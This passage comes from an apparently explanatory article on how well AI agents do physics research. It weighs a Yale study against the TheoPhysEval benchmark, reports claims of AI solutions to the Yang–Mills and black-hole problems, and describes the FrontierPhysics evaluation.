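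The Yale result is weaker evidence than TheoPhysEval's scores. The paper doesn't name the open problems, count them or state how long the agents worked. Physicists haven't solved them either, so the failures don't show that agents are worse than people at research. Testing that would require giving physicists and agents the same unsolved problems and the same amount of time.

The result also dates from September, and agents have made progress on open problems since then. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical foundation for the theories behind the nuclear forces, and that Claude has solved an open problem about black holes. Critics think OpenAI oversold its result. Both problems were precise enough for a proof checker or an independent recalculation to confirm the answer. Areas such as quantum gravity, where the goals are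 less clear and experiments aren't feasible, have no comparable check. As of early December 2026, no AI had led a major discovery in physics.

Some evaluators are trying to test more of the research process. In FrontierPhysics, which Artificial Analysis now runs, agents review the literature, carry out simulations or analyses, and submit their results with a manuscript.
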